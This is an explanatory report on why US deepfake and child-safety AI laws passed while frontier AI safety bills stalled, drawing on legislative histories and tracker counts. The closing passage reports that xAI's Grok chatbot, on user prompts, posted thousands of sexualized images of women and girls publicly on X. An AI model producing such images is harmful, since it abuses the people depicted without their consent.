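# Why AI laws on deepfakes and child safety passed while bills on catastrophic AI risk stalled

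## The two kinds of bill and the explanations on offer

American lawmakers began to take up artificial intelligence regularly after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. By 2024 state legislators were introducing nearly 700 AI bills a year, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). Legislatures have passed many laws against particular abuses of AI, such as fake sexual images of real people, faked recordings of election candidates and chatbots that put children at risk. But bills meant to prevent a catastrophe from the most advanced AI systems have more often been vetoed, lost their strongest provisions or never left committee.

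The two kinds of bill differ in degree: in how often they become law, and in how much of the original text is left when they do. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most advanced systems, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms, though Congress has enacted none. Most AI bills of every kind fail, including popular ones about specific harms. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, passed the Senate in January 2026 and then stalled in the House. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) describes Hilton, herself a victim, returning in November to ask for a vote, ten months after she first made the case there.

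### Telling the two kinds apart

A harm-specific bill deals with one named harm that is already happening to people. Many of these bills concern deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video made or altered by AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Sharing a sexual deepfake without the person's consent is a form of intimate-image abuse, as is sharing a real intimate photograph without consent or threatening to share either. Other bills of this kind deal with nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, or with companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing emotional or social conversation.

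A frontier safety bill imposes duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent catastrophic harm. Legislators usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, sometimes adding a test of cost or revenue. They set a high threshold for catastrophe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares current state bills. Their thresholds are 50 to 100 deaths for human harm and a billion dollars of damage for economic harm.

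Three questions usually tell the two apart: who bears the duty, whether the law acts before or after the harm, and whom it protects.

The two kinds of bill place duties on different parties. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main federal law on intimate-image abuse, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images and requires social media platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. It places no duty on the company whose software produced the image. A frontier safety law creates a developer duty, an obligation on the company that builds the system, regardless of who misuses it. In the bills that CSIS compared, the central developer duty is to write and publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires a yearly third-party audit, in which an independent body checks the developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,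 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The two kinds of bill also differ in when they apply. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies once someone has published an image. The DEFIANCE Act would also work after the fact, through a private right of action, which would let injured people sue for themselves. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 where the image is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and a ten-year period in which to sue. A frontier safety law has to apply earlier, because its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

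An intimate-image law protects the person in the picture, while a frontier safety law protects the public at large. If a frontier safety law works, nobody will be able to show that it saved them in particular.

### How a bill passes or dies

In Congress and the state legislatures, a bill normally goes to a committee, whose chair has a large say in whether it gets a hearing or a vote. Most bills never leave committee. Congress had dozens of AI bills across its two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced one that would make platforms remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). That bill still had to go through every later step.

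The next stage is a vote of the full chamber. The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. If one does, the majority leader must find floor time, and opponents can usually force the sponsors to gather 60 of 100 votes to end debate. A bill without determined opponents therefore takes almost no floor time, while a contested one must compete with everything else on the calendar. The leader's control of that calendar is one reason Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Senators Schumer and Van Hollen about the contest for majority leader in November 2026. In the letter, which his office (2026) published, he complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI and asked for a plan from day one.

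Both chambers must also agree on the same text. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House had removed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) that senators call essential. The DEFIANCE Act, by contrast, has not had a House vote. The House received it from the Senate and is holding it "at the desk".

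A bill that clears both chambers goes to the president or, in a state, to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions another way around a veto, which is to insert AI provisions into the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the frontier safety bill S.B. 1047 but signed 18 laws on narrower uses of AI, as Brookings notes. Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination out of concern for innovation.

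Federal law can preempt, or override, even a state law already in force. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no preemption clause, and the DEFIANCE Act would leave in place any state law that protects victims at least as well. Recent federal drafts on AI in general, by contrast, would preempt state laws. A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government a new power to block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

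The main events run as follows, with CSIS as the source for the state bills of 2024 and 2025, the moratorium and the executive order:

- September 2024: Newsom vetoes S.B. 1047.
- Spring 2025: Congress passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
- Mid-2025: Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 2025: Newsom signs S.B. 53, a lighter frontier safety law.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, the second state frontier safety law.
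- December 2025: President Donald Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- January 13, 2026: The Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act.
- June 2026: The House passes its children's online safety package.
- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs the third state frontier safety law.
- September 2026: Senate negotiators draft a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.
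- November 3, 2026: Democrats win control of the next Congress, with Trump still holding the veto.

### Wilson's scheme: who pays and who gains

Political scientists have a standard tool for comparing the prospects of different policies. It comes from James Q. Wilson of Harvard, who edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* traces the tool to Wilson's earlier book *Political Organizations*. It also reports that he sent students out to study government agencies, partly to test "capture" theory, the view that regulated industries end up getting the rules they want. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) reports that Wilson found capture theory much too simple.

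Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs fall on few people or many, and whether their benefits go to few or many. The examples in the grid are from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | Benefits go to few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on few | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| Costs fall on many | Client politics (river and harbor works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

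The reasoning depends on who has enough at stake to organize. A town that gets a new harbor gains a lot, while each taxpayer elsewhere loses too little to fight it. With a proposal to close a loophole, the few who would lose will hire lobbyists, and the many who would gain may not notice. Such a policy needs someone, often a legislator or a campaigner, to rally the public behind it, which is why it is called "entrepreneurial".

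A frontier safety bill belongs in the entrepreneurial cell because its costs fall on a handful of developers and its benefits, if there are any, go to everyone. Environmental law is the usual parallel. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, discusses the argument that interest-group politics will underrepresent people who want clean air, because they are numerous and disorganized while the costs fall on relatively few companies. Congress did pass clean air laws, so bills in this cell can succeed, though they are hard to pass.

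The intimate-image law is harder to classify. It greatly benefits each victim, but victims are a small share of the population. Its burden falls on offenders, who are unlikely to form a lobby, and more lightly on platforms. That is closest to client politics, although victims of abuse are hardly the well-connected trade group that "client" suggests. If everyone with a photograph online counts as a beneficiary, the law belongs in the majoritarian cell instead. Under either classification, no small organized group bears a heavy burden.

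Two bills on the same subject can fall into different cells of Wilson's typology, depending on their wording. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, points out that Wilson classified changes in policy by how each change affects the distribution of costs and benefits. An intimate-image bill that imposed expensive duties on platforms would face different opponents from one that only punished offenders. Likewise, S.B. 1047 would have imposed heavier duties on developers than the later state laws do, including a requirement that they be able to shut a model down completely.

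The scheme has a known weakness that affects frontier safety bills. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whose review DeLong cites, asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. The benefit of a frontier safety law depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the law would reduce that chance, and people who study the question disagree widely about both.

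### Six explanations

Wilson thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be of little use, just as a single explanation of disease would be. There are at least six explanations for why the AI bills fared differently, and evidence could count against any of them.

1. Identifiable victims. Psychologists use the term identifiable victim effect for people's tendency to give more help to a particular, identified person than to anonymous or statistical victims. If legislators share it, bills should move when a victim comes forward, and bills that protect nobody in particular should lag, whatever their subject. It would count against this explanation if election deepfake laws, which protect voters at large, passed as readily as intimate-image laws.

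2. Low cost to industry. Pritzker offered a version of this at the Illinois signing, blaming federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported. On this view harm-specific bills pass because they ask little of large companies, and frontier safety bills should pass once their authors cut them down to roughly what developers already do. A costly child-safety law that passed over the united opposition of the big technology companies would be a problem for it.

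3. Fit with existing law. The DEFIANCE Act would expand a federal right to sue over real intimate images that dates from 2022. The drafters of a frontier safety bill have to settle what a frontier model is, what counts as a catastrophe and what a developer must report, mostly without precedents. The prediction is that bills extending an existing crime or right pass sooner than bills creating a new kind of duty, in every subject area. Quick adoption of novel duties for chatbot companies would count against it.

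4. Public support. Perhaps voters simply want harm-specific laws more, or care about them more when they vote. Polls should then show a gap between the two kinds of bill in the strength of support as well as its breadth. If equally large and equally committed majorities back both, this explanation fails.

5. Documented harm. Newsom's veto message on S.B. 1047 rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, in the passage that Brookings quotes. This differs from the point about identifiable victims because a table of anonymous cases would satisfy it. It predicts that frontier safety bills will advance after serious incidents. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition. A run of laws against some harm that nobody had yet measured would be evidence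 the other way.

6. The choices of a few veto-holders. Governors, committee chairs, chamber leaders and the president can each stop a bill that most legislators would vote for. If their individual judgments decide the matter, similar bills should meet different fates under different officeholders, and a bill's prospects should change when the office changes hands. The explanation would be in trouble if frontier safety bills failed at much the same rate under officeholders of very different views.

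Most of the explanations predict the same outcome for the clearest examples. A simple intimate-image bill has an identifiable victim, costs large companies little, extends laws that courts already apply, and addresses harm that has already occurred. A demanding frontier safety bill differs in all four ways, so comparing the two cannot show which differences matter. Mixed cases are more informative. Companion-chatbot bills put duties on companies, as frontier safety bills do, but they protect children whom legislators can point to. In 2024, at least 16 states passed bills on AI in elections, according to Brookings, even though the effect of such material on voters was uncertain. The DEFIANCE Act has a famous victim and an existing statute behind it, but it is still pending in the House.

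## Counts of bills introduced and enacted

American states enacted 276 laws that deal with AI in some way between 2023 and 2025, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Of these laws, 82 (30%) are about deepfakes, and 38 states have at least one deepfake law. Only 33 (12%) put specific rules on developers or on deployers (businesses that use AI systems), and all 33 come from 12 states.

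Hayden's total combines lists from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers, and MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients. It includes anything that touched AI, even budget lines for university courses. The largest group, at 85 laws, covers government's own use of AI and committees to study it. The deepfake group has 26 laws on child sexual abuse material, 29 on sexual deepfakes of adults, 30 on political advertising and 2 on telemarketing. Those add up to 87, more than the largest group has, so some laws must appear under two headings.

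Hayden was also arguing against David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who had cited 1,200 state AI bills as grounds for preemption. Hayden replied that few bills pass and fewer still bind AI companies. People tend to count introductions when they want state regulation to look extensive and enacted mandates when they want it to look modest. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology firms, emphasizes introductions. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), which announced the association's December landscape report, warned of fragmented rules and noted that nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced AI legislation.

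### The arithmetic for 2025 and 2026

By November 21, 2025, states had introduced 1,136 AI bills that year and enacted 136 of them, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). That is 12% of the bills introduced, although MultiState's text gives 10%. MultiState puts the average enactment rate for state bills on all subjects at under 15%, so AI bills do not fail unusually often.

Of the 136 laws, 110 place no mandate on private developers or deployers. These include 65 on deepfakes, most of which restrict what a person may create or share, and 19 that bind only public bodies. The rest of the 110 take steps such as setting up a task force. The other 26 laws, which do contain a private-sector mandate, amount to about 2% of the bills introduced.

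MultiState lists only 10 of those 26 laws under developers, though Hayden describes all 26 as directly regulating AI companies. The others include rules for health insurers, for utilities deciding whether to cut off service in an emergency, and for food delivery apps, which must let customers reach a human. Only one of the 26, California's S.B. 53, is a frontier safety law. If we count only laws aimed at companies that build AI, the figure is closer to 1% of bills than 2%.

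The full-year totals barely change these proportions. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports 1,208 bills and 144 laws. Of those laws, 67 addressed deepfakes and 28 contained private-sector mandates. In 2024, states enacted 99 of 635 bills, or 16%, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

In 2026, lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, which represents startups. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws passed in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Ten of the states without a law were still in session.

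### Where the trackers disagree

The trackers disagree even on how many AI laws states passed in 2025. NCSL counted about 100, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025), and MultiState counted 144. A Stanford University report gives a count of 150, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), and Brennen counted 159.

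Counts by subject differ much more. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* lists 223 bills on public-sector governance, while MultiState found 64 on state government's use of AI. For deepfakes, Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 174 laws from 2019 to July 10, 2025, 82% of them from 2024 or 2025. That is roughly 143 laws in about eighteen months, compared with Hayden's 82 for three full years. Part of the gap arises because Ballotpedia includes bills on creative rights, fraud and official studies, while Hayden puts laws on a performer's voice and likeness under another heading. Deepfake laws made up 30% of AI laws in Hayden's count for 2023 to 2025 and 47% in MultiState's for 2025 alone.

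A tracker's purpose determines which bills it counts, and this can remove the contrast between the two kinds of bill. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data policy, wanted to know what companies would have to comply with. Its report, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), therefore left out updates to criminal statutes and bills on elections, which excluded most deepfake laws. It counted 210 bills, while other trackers counted over 1,000.

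Frontier safety bills are hard to find in any of these lists. The NCSL scheme that Gluck and colleagues reproduce has no heading for them. CCIA's *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025) lists S.B. 53 under "safety guardrails", which also covers requirements to disclose a model's biases. Even counts of laws on developers and deployers differ between sources. Hayden found such laws in 12 states over three years, while MultiState lists 26 from 13 states in 2025 alone.

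### Enactment rates by subject

MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) is the best single source for enactment rates because it counts both bills introduced and laws enacted. For chatbots, the bill count comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) and the law count from Brennen.

| Subject | Period | Bills introduced | Laws | Enactment rate |
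|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 2025 | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| Government use of AI | 2025 | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| Health care | 2025 | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| Chatbots | 2026, laws to July 1 | about 126 | 14 | 11% |
| Frontier safety | 2024 to 2026 | at least 14 | 3 | at most 21% |

Deepfake bills passed at a higher rate than other AI bills. When MultiState made this count, states had enacted just under 11% of 1,080 AI bills, but only about 6% of those that weren't about deepfakes. MultiState calls deepfakes, especially sexual ones, "an easy target" for lawmakers. It also describes all 68 deepfake laws as being about sexual deepfakes, which appears to be a mistake, since Ballotpedia had already found eight on political communications by July. The chatbot rate is a minimum because, as Jones reports, California enacted several more chatbot bills after July.

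No tracker gives the number of frontier bills for the whole period, so the frontier row combines several sources. Gluck and colleagues put frontier and foundation models at 2.9% of their 2025 entries, or about six or seven bills. They name S.B. 1047 from 2024 and five states with bills in 2025: California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois. For 2026, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) adds bills in Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah and three more in Illinois. CSIS adds S.B. 315, the Illinois bill that became law. That makes at least 14 bills in nine states, with three enacted. The list is surely incomplete, so the true enactment rate is lower than 21%.

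In 2025, two of six or seven frontier safety bills became law, a higher rate than for deepfake bills, though the numbers are so small that a single veto would have halved it. Frontier safety still produced fewer laws, mostly because legislators introduced fewer bills, perhaps fifteen or twenty in three years compared with about 300 deepfake bills in one year. An account of why so few frontier safety laws exist has to explain why so few bills were introduced as well as why some failed.

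### Party and state

Both parties pass deepfake laws. Of the 174 that Ballotpedia counted from 2019 to mid-2025, 80 came from states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, 69 from states where Democrats did, and 25 from states with divided control. Governors vetoed only seven deepfake bills in that time.

Sponsorship seems to matter more than party control. In 2025, legislatures considered 141 deepfake bills with only Democratic sponsors, 88 with only Republican sponsors and 106 with both. By July 10 they had enacted 15 (11%), 14 (16%) and 30 (28%) of these, respectively. Bipartisan sponsorship may help a bill pass, but uncontroversial bills also attract sponsors from both parties, and these figures cannot separate the two effects. The July cutoff also understates the Democratic rate, since California's governor signs many bills in the fall.

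Democrats introduced 75% of the wider set of industry-related AI bills in 2025 and Republicans 25%, but Republicans sponsored about 41% of those enacted, according to Gluck and colleagues. A Republican bill was therefore about twice as likely to pass as a Democratic one. Republican bills more often protected companies from liability or governed the state's own use of AI, which may explain much of the difference.

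Frontier safety laws follow party lines more closely than chatbot laws do. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures. Legislators in Republican-controlled Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced frontier bills in 2026, but none had passed when Brennen reviewed the sessions in July. In the first half of 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control enacted a chatbot law.

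States also differ in the share of AI bills they pass. Across the five most common topics in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later*. California and Texas together account for 12 of the 26 private-sector mandates on MultiState's list.

### What a count leaves out

A count gives every law the same weight. MultiState's list has one entry for Oregon's law barring anything nonhuman from using a nurse's title and one entry for S.B. 53.

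Near-copies inflate the totals. New York often introduces the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts such a pair once among enacted laws but twice among introduced bills, which lowers the enactment rate. Two of the 2026 Illinois frontier bills make the same change to the state's public records law, and the Massachusetts frontier bill reproduces California's text.

States have to duplicate each other's deepfake laws to some extent, because a state crime applies only in that state and victims everywhere need their own legislature to act. By July 2025, 45 states had laws on sexual deepfakes. Frontier AI developers are few and sell nationally, so a safety framework written for California presumably covers people in other states too. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators would bring it close to California's law. A fourth or fifth state copying that text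 would add to the count without adding much protection, so the small number of frontier AI laws makes the gap with deepfake legislation look bigger than it is.

Enactment rates also have a selection problem. Sponsors mostly choose bills they expect to pass, and they weaken those bills when they meet resistance. S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act both left out the third-party audits that S.B. 1047 would have required. Texas enacted a bill on responsible AI in 2025 after most of its private-sector mandates were removed. Counts include all three as successes but omit stronger bills that legislators decided were not worth introducing.

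### Duties on companies

Bills that impose duties on AI companies seldom become law, whether the harm they address is present or future. The 2% figure suggests this, but a low count could also mean that few legislators proposed such duties.

Deepfake laws allow a direct comparison between regulating users and regulating companies, because the harm is much the same in both cases. Of the 64 deepfake laws that Ballotpedia counted in the first half of 2025, 42 dealt with sexual material and only 9 regulated companies that supply deepfake software or platforms that carry deepfakes. So even for a harm that is already happening to identifiable people, legislators mostly acted against users.

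Frontier safety bills, which address a harm that has not happened, have done better than bills on algorithmic discrimination, which address present harms. The discrimination bills would put duties on companies over AI decisions about jobs, housing or credit. Gluck and colleagues found that 19 of the 2025 bills on such high-risk systems never got past introduction, and no state enacted a new standalone law. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024, then delayed it and scaled it back in 2026.

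It is harder to establish whether a duty on companies makes a bill less likely to pass. In the NCSL data that Gluck and colleagues analyzed, 30% of bills introduced in 2025 placed obligations on industry, while on MultiState's count 19% of enacted laws did. Together, these shares imply that about 8% of bills with industry duties passed, against 14% of the others. This estimate is rough because the two trackers use different definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's list gives weaker evidence of a difference. About 147 of its 210 bills regulated industry directly, and 20 of those passed their legislatures. But nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's signature, and three of those, California's S.B. 7, S.B. 11 and A.B. 1064, apparently never got it, since MultiState's late-November list of enacted mandates omits them. Without those three, the rate is about 12%, the same as for AI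 bills in general. That rate includes a few laws that favor industry, such as Montana's "right to compute".

I would therefore put most weight on the absolute scarcity of these laws and less on any penalty per bill.

Chatbot bills are the main exception. Only California and New York enacted companion-chatbot laws in 2025, but 14 states had passed one or a similar law by July 2026, and most of these laws put duties on the company running the chatbot. An 11% enactment rate with half the year to go is close to normal for AI bills. One reason they passed may be that President Trump's order against state AI laws listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states, as Brennen points out. But legislators in both parties were also willing to regulate AI companies to protect children, even while they were giving up on doing so for job applicants and tenants.

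## Intimate-image deepfake laws

When people began using AI to make fake nudes of real women, most American states already had "revenge porn" laws, which ban sharing someone's intimate photographs without consent. Legislators started passing them in the early 2010s, after websites specializing in such pictures appeared. By 2023, 48 states had one in some form (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*). But many of these laws were written on the assumption that the body in the picture was the victim's own, and in a deepfake it usually isn't.

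### Extending the revenge-porn statutes

Virginia closed that gap in 2019 by adding one sentence to its existing statute, which made it a crime to maliciously share a nude image of "another person" without permission and with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. The new sentence extended "another person" to include any recognizable person whose picture was used to make or alter the image. The prohibited act, the required intent and the penalty (a misdemeanor with up to a year in jail) did not change.

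Other states took a similar approach. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, which draws on a tracker of state AI bills, describes a common drafting pattern in which bills define who is protected and from what conduct, set a punishment and refer to existing crimes. Colorado also gave victims civil remedies in 2025. CAID concludes that bills which borrow from existing law pass, while those that need new regulatory structures tend to stall. This is the "fit with existing law" explanation, but CAID does little to test it. It gives no separate enactment rate for intimate-image bills, and it wrongly lists the DEFIANCE Act as law since 2024.

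Laws on sexual deepfakes spread faster than the original intimate-image statutes, and alarm about AI may account for part of the difference. The original statutes took about a decade to reach 48 states, while 45 states had laws on sexual deepfakes by mid-2025, six years after the first ones.

Federal history fits the explanation less well. Congress repeatedly failed to criminalize sharing real intimate images of adults without consent, including through the SHIELD Act of 2023, even though it had dozens of state statutes to copy. The law it finally passed in 2025 covers both real and AI-generated images, so Congress banned the older abuse only when it also banned the newer one. Legal precedent had existed during the earlier failures, while the newer elements were AI, a group of teenage victims and a First Lady who took up their cause.

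### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Elliston Berry, a Texas student, was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her and circulated them on Snapchat. The images stayed up for months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted the company. According to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026), Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, as the other lead sponsor. Francesca Mani, a New Jersey student who had a similar experience, campaigned for the bill and for a law in her own state, which Governor Phil Murphy signed beside her in April 2025. Pluribus News' *Deepfake legislation gains momentum as lawmakers seek to curb AI misuse* reports that a former television meteorologist testified in Tennessee that scammers had used semi-nude deepfakes of her to get money from her fans.

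The Senate passed a first version in December 2024, but the House did not take it up before that Congress ended. The Senate unanimously passed the bill again in February 2025. Melania Trump then began promoting it and met victims at the Capitol in March. The House approved it on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it on May 19. The Senate had already passed the bill twice before the First Lady got involved, so any influence she had was probably on the House.

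The Act's criminal ban covers both real photographs and AI fakes, but a fake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that publication caused harm or was intended to, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish is also a crime. These criminal provisions took effect the day the Act was signed, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026).

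Platforms had a further year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to give people a way to report intimate images of themselves. They must remove a reported image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. These rules apply to any website, app or online service that provides a forum for users' own content, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

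Shortly before the deadline, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent reminders to 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X. The agency's announcement (FTC, 2026) thanked the First Lady by name. A day after the deadline, the agency warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools. The Act does not ban such tools, so the agency relied on the removal duty, because the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images. In September the agency was still inviting victims to file complaints through a reporting website (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

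Criminal enforcement has gone further. In September 2026 James Strahler became the first person sentenced under the Act, receiving 15 years. His crimes involved real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). So most of that term must reflect more than a single published deepfake. Authorities have also seized web domains under the Act, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by NCOSE, an advocacy group that lobbied for the law.

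Meta and Snap, whose services the removal duty covers, both endorsed the bill. The added cost was probably small for companies of their size, since they already employed moderators and took reports of abusive images. A small forum run by volunteers would have to build more of this with less money. The Act also does not address companies whose models generate the images, which removed one likely source of opposition.

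### The free-speech objections

The bill's critics were mainly civil-liberties groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned in a statement quoted by Pluribus News that the bill "threatens free expression, user privacy, and due process". EFF objected mainly to the removal duty, which gives a platform 48 hours to decide whether a request is genuine. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes lawful material in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the material no right to contest its removal.

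A cautious company will therefore remove almost anything that someone reports, and EFF expected many companies to rely on automated filters. People could exploit this to suppress consensual adult material, satire or news reporting. President Trump gave critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. EFF also worried that encrypted services could not easily comply because they cannot see what their users send.

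Cruz replied that the bill was narrowly drawn. It punishes only knowing publication, a fake must pass the reasonable-person test, and people who share an image in good faith, such as to report it to the police, commit no crime. These points answer objections to the criminal offence well, but they do less to answer EFF's, because a removal request takes effect without a court deciding whether someone broke the law. The request must include a signature and a statement of good faith, but the Act sets no penalty for a false one.

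Only two House members voted no. A court challenge to the removal duty could still give the objections more weight than Congress did.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people whom the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover. As Semblen explains, a victim could sue someone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake without publishing it, or who requested and received one. The person sued must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored whether they did.

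The bill first met opposition in the Senate, where Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected in June 2024 that it was too broad and that platforms making honest efforts to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The Senate passed it unanimously the following month, but it lapsed in the House. The Senate passed it unanimously again in January 2026.

In the House, the bill is led by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who has described seeing a sexual deepfake of herself, and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. It has nearly 60 co-sponsors from both parties. In July, Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but acknowledged that the committee had no plans to act on it. Four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run in 2028, according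 to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026).

Those four are anonymous and want the bill passed, so their account calls for some caution. But Lee spoke publicly of her "growing concern" and said such a consideration should not stand in the way of a vote. Open opposition is also hard to find. Semblen records eight members of Congress in favor, none against and 525 who have not stated a position. OpenAI supports the bill. So does the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, because the bill targets the people who make and spread the images rather than platforms.

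The House had not voted on the DEFIANCE Act by December 2, despite support from Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that if the House does not act before it adjourns, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

Comparing the two federal bills helps separate explanations that usually predict the same outcome. Both bills concern the same abuse and had victims whom legislators could meet, and the Senate passed each of them twice. TAKE IT DOWN had a Republican lead sponsor and the First Lady's support. The DEFIANCE Act's best-known champion in the House is a Democrat whom Republicans may soon face in a presidential race. The difference in outcome supports the explanation that a few people with the power to block a bill decide whether it passes. Two bills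 are a small sample, though, and their remedies also differ, which matters because some legislators who will vote for a new crime dislike creating new lawsuits.

### From users to tools

In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a paper for the Mercatus Center (a market-oriented research institute), Ball defends the states' practice of punishing users rather than regulating tools. Ball argues that laws punishing users remedy a demonstrable harm, whereas duties on developers may require things that are technically impossible.

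In June 2024 Molly Kelley of Minnesota learned that a family friend had used photographs from her social media to make pornographic images of her. He had done the same to about 80 women in the state. Minnesota had banned the spread of sexual deepfakes in 2023, but victims had to show that someone had shared the images. "That's hard to do, and sometimes we just don't have it," Kelley said in MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). Kelley and two other victims backed a bill against the software itself.

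Bans on tools were still new. In 2025, Tennessee made it a felony to produce or distribute software specifically designed to create child sexual abuse material with AI, a purpose that was already criminal. Kelley's bill would also apply to general-purpose products that let users make fake nudes of adults.

The Grok scandal then showed how much that difference mattered. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, operates inside the social network X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that in December 2025 users began prompting Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and that it posted thousands of sexualized images directly in replies on the site. Earlier nudification tools had mostly been specialist apps with obscure owners, whereas Grok was a major AI developer's flagship product and produced these images in public.

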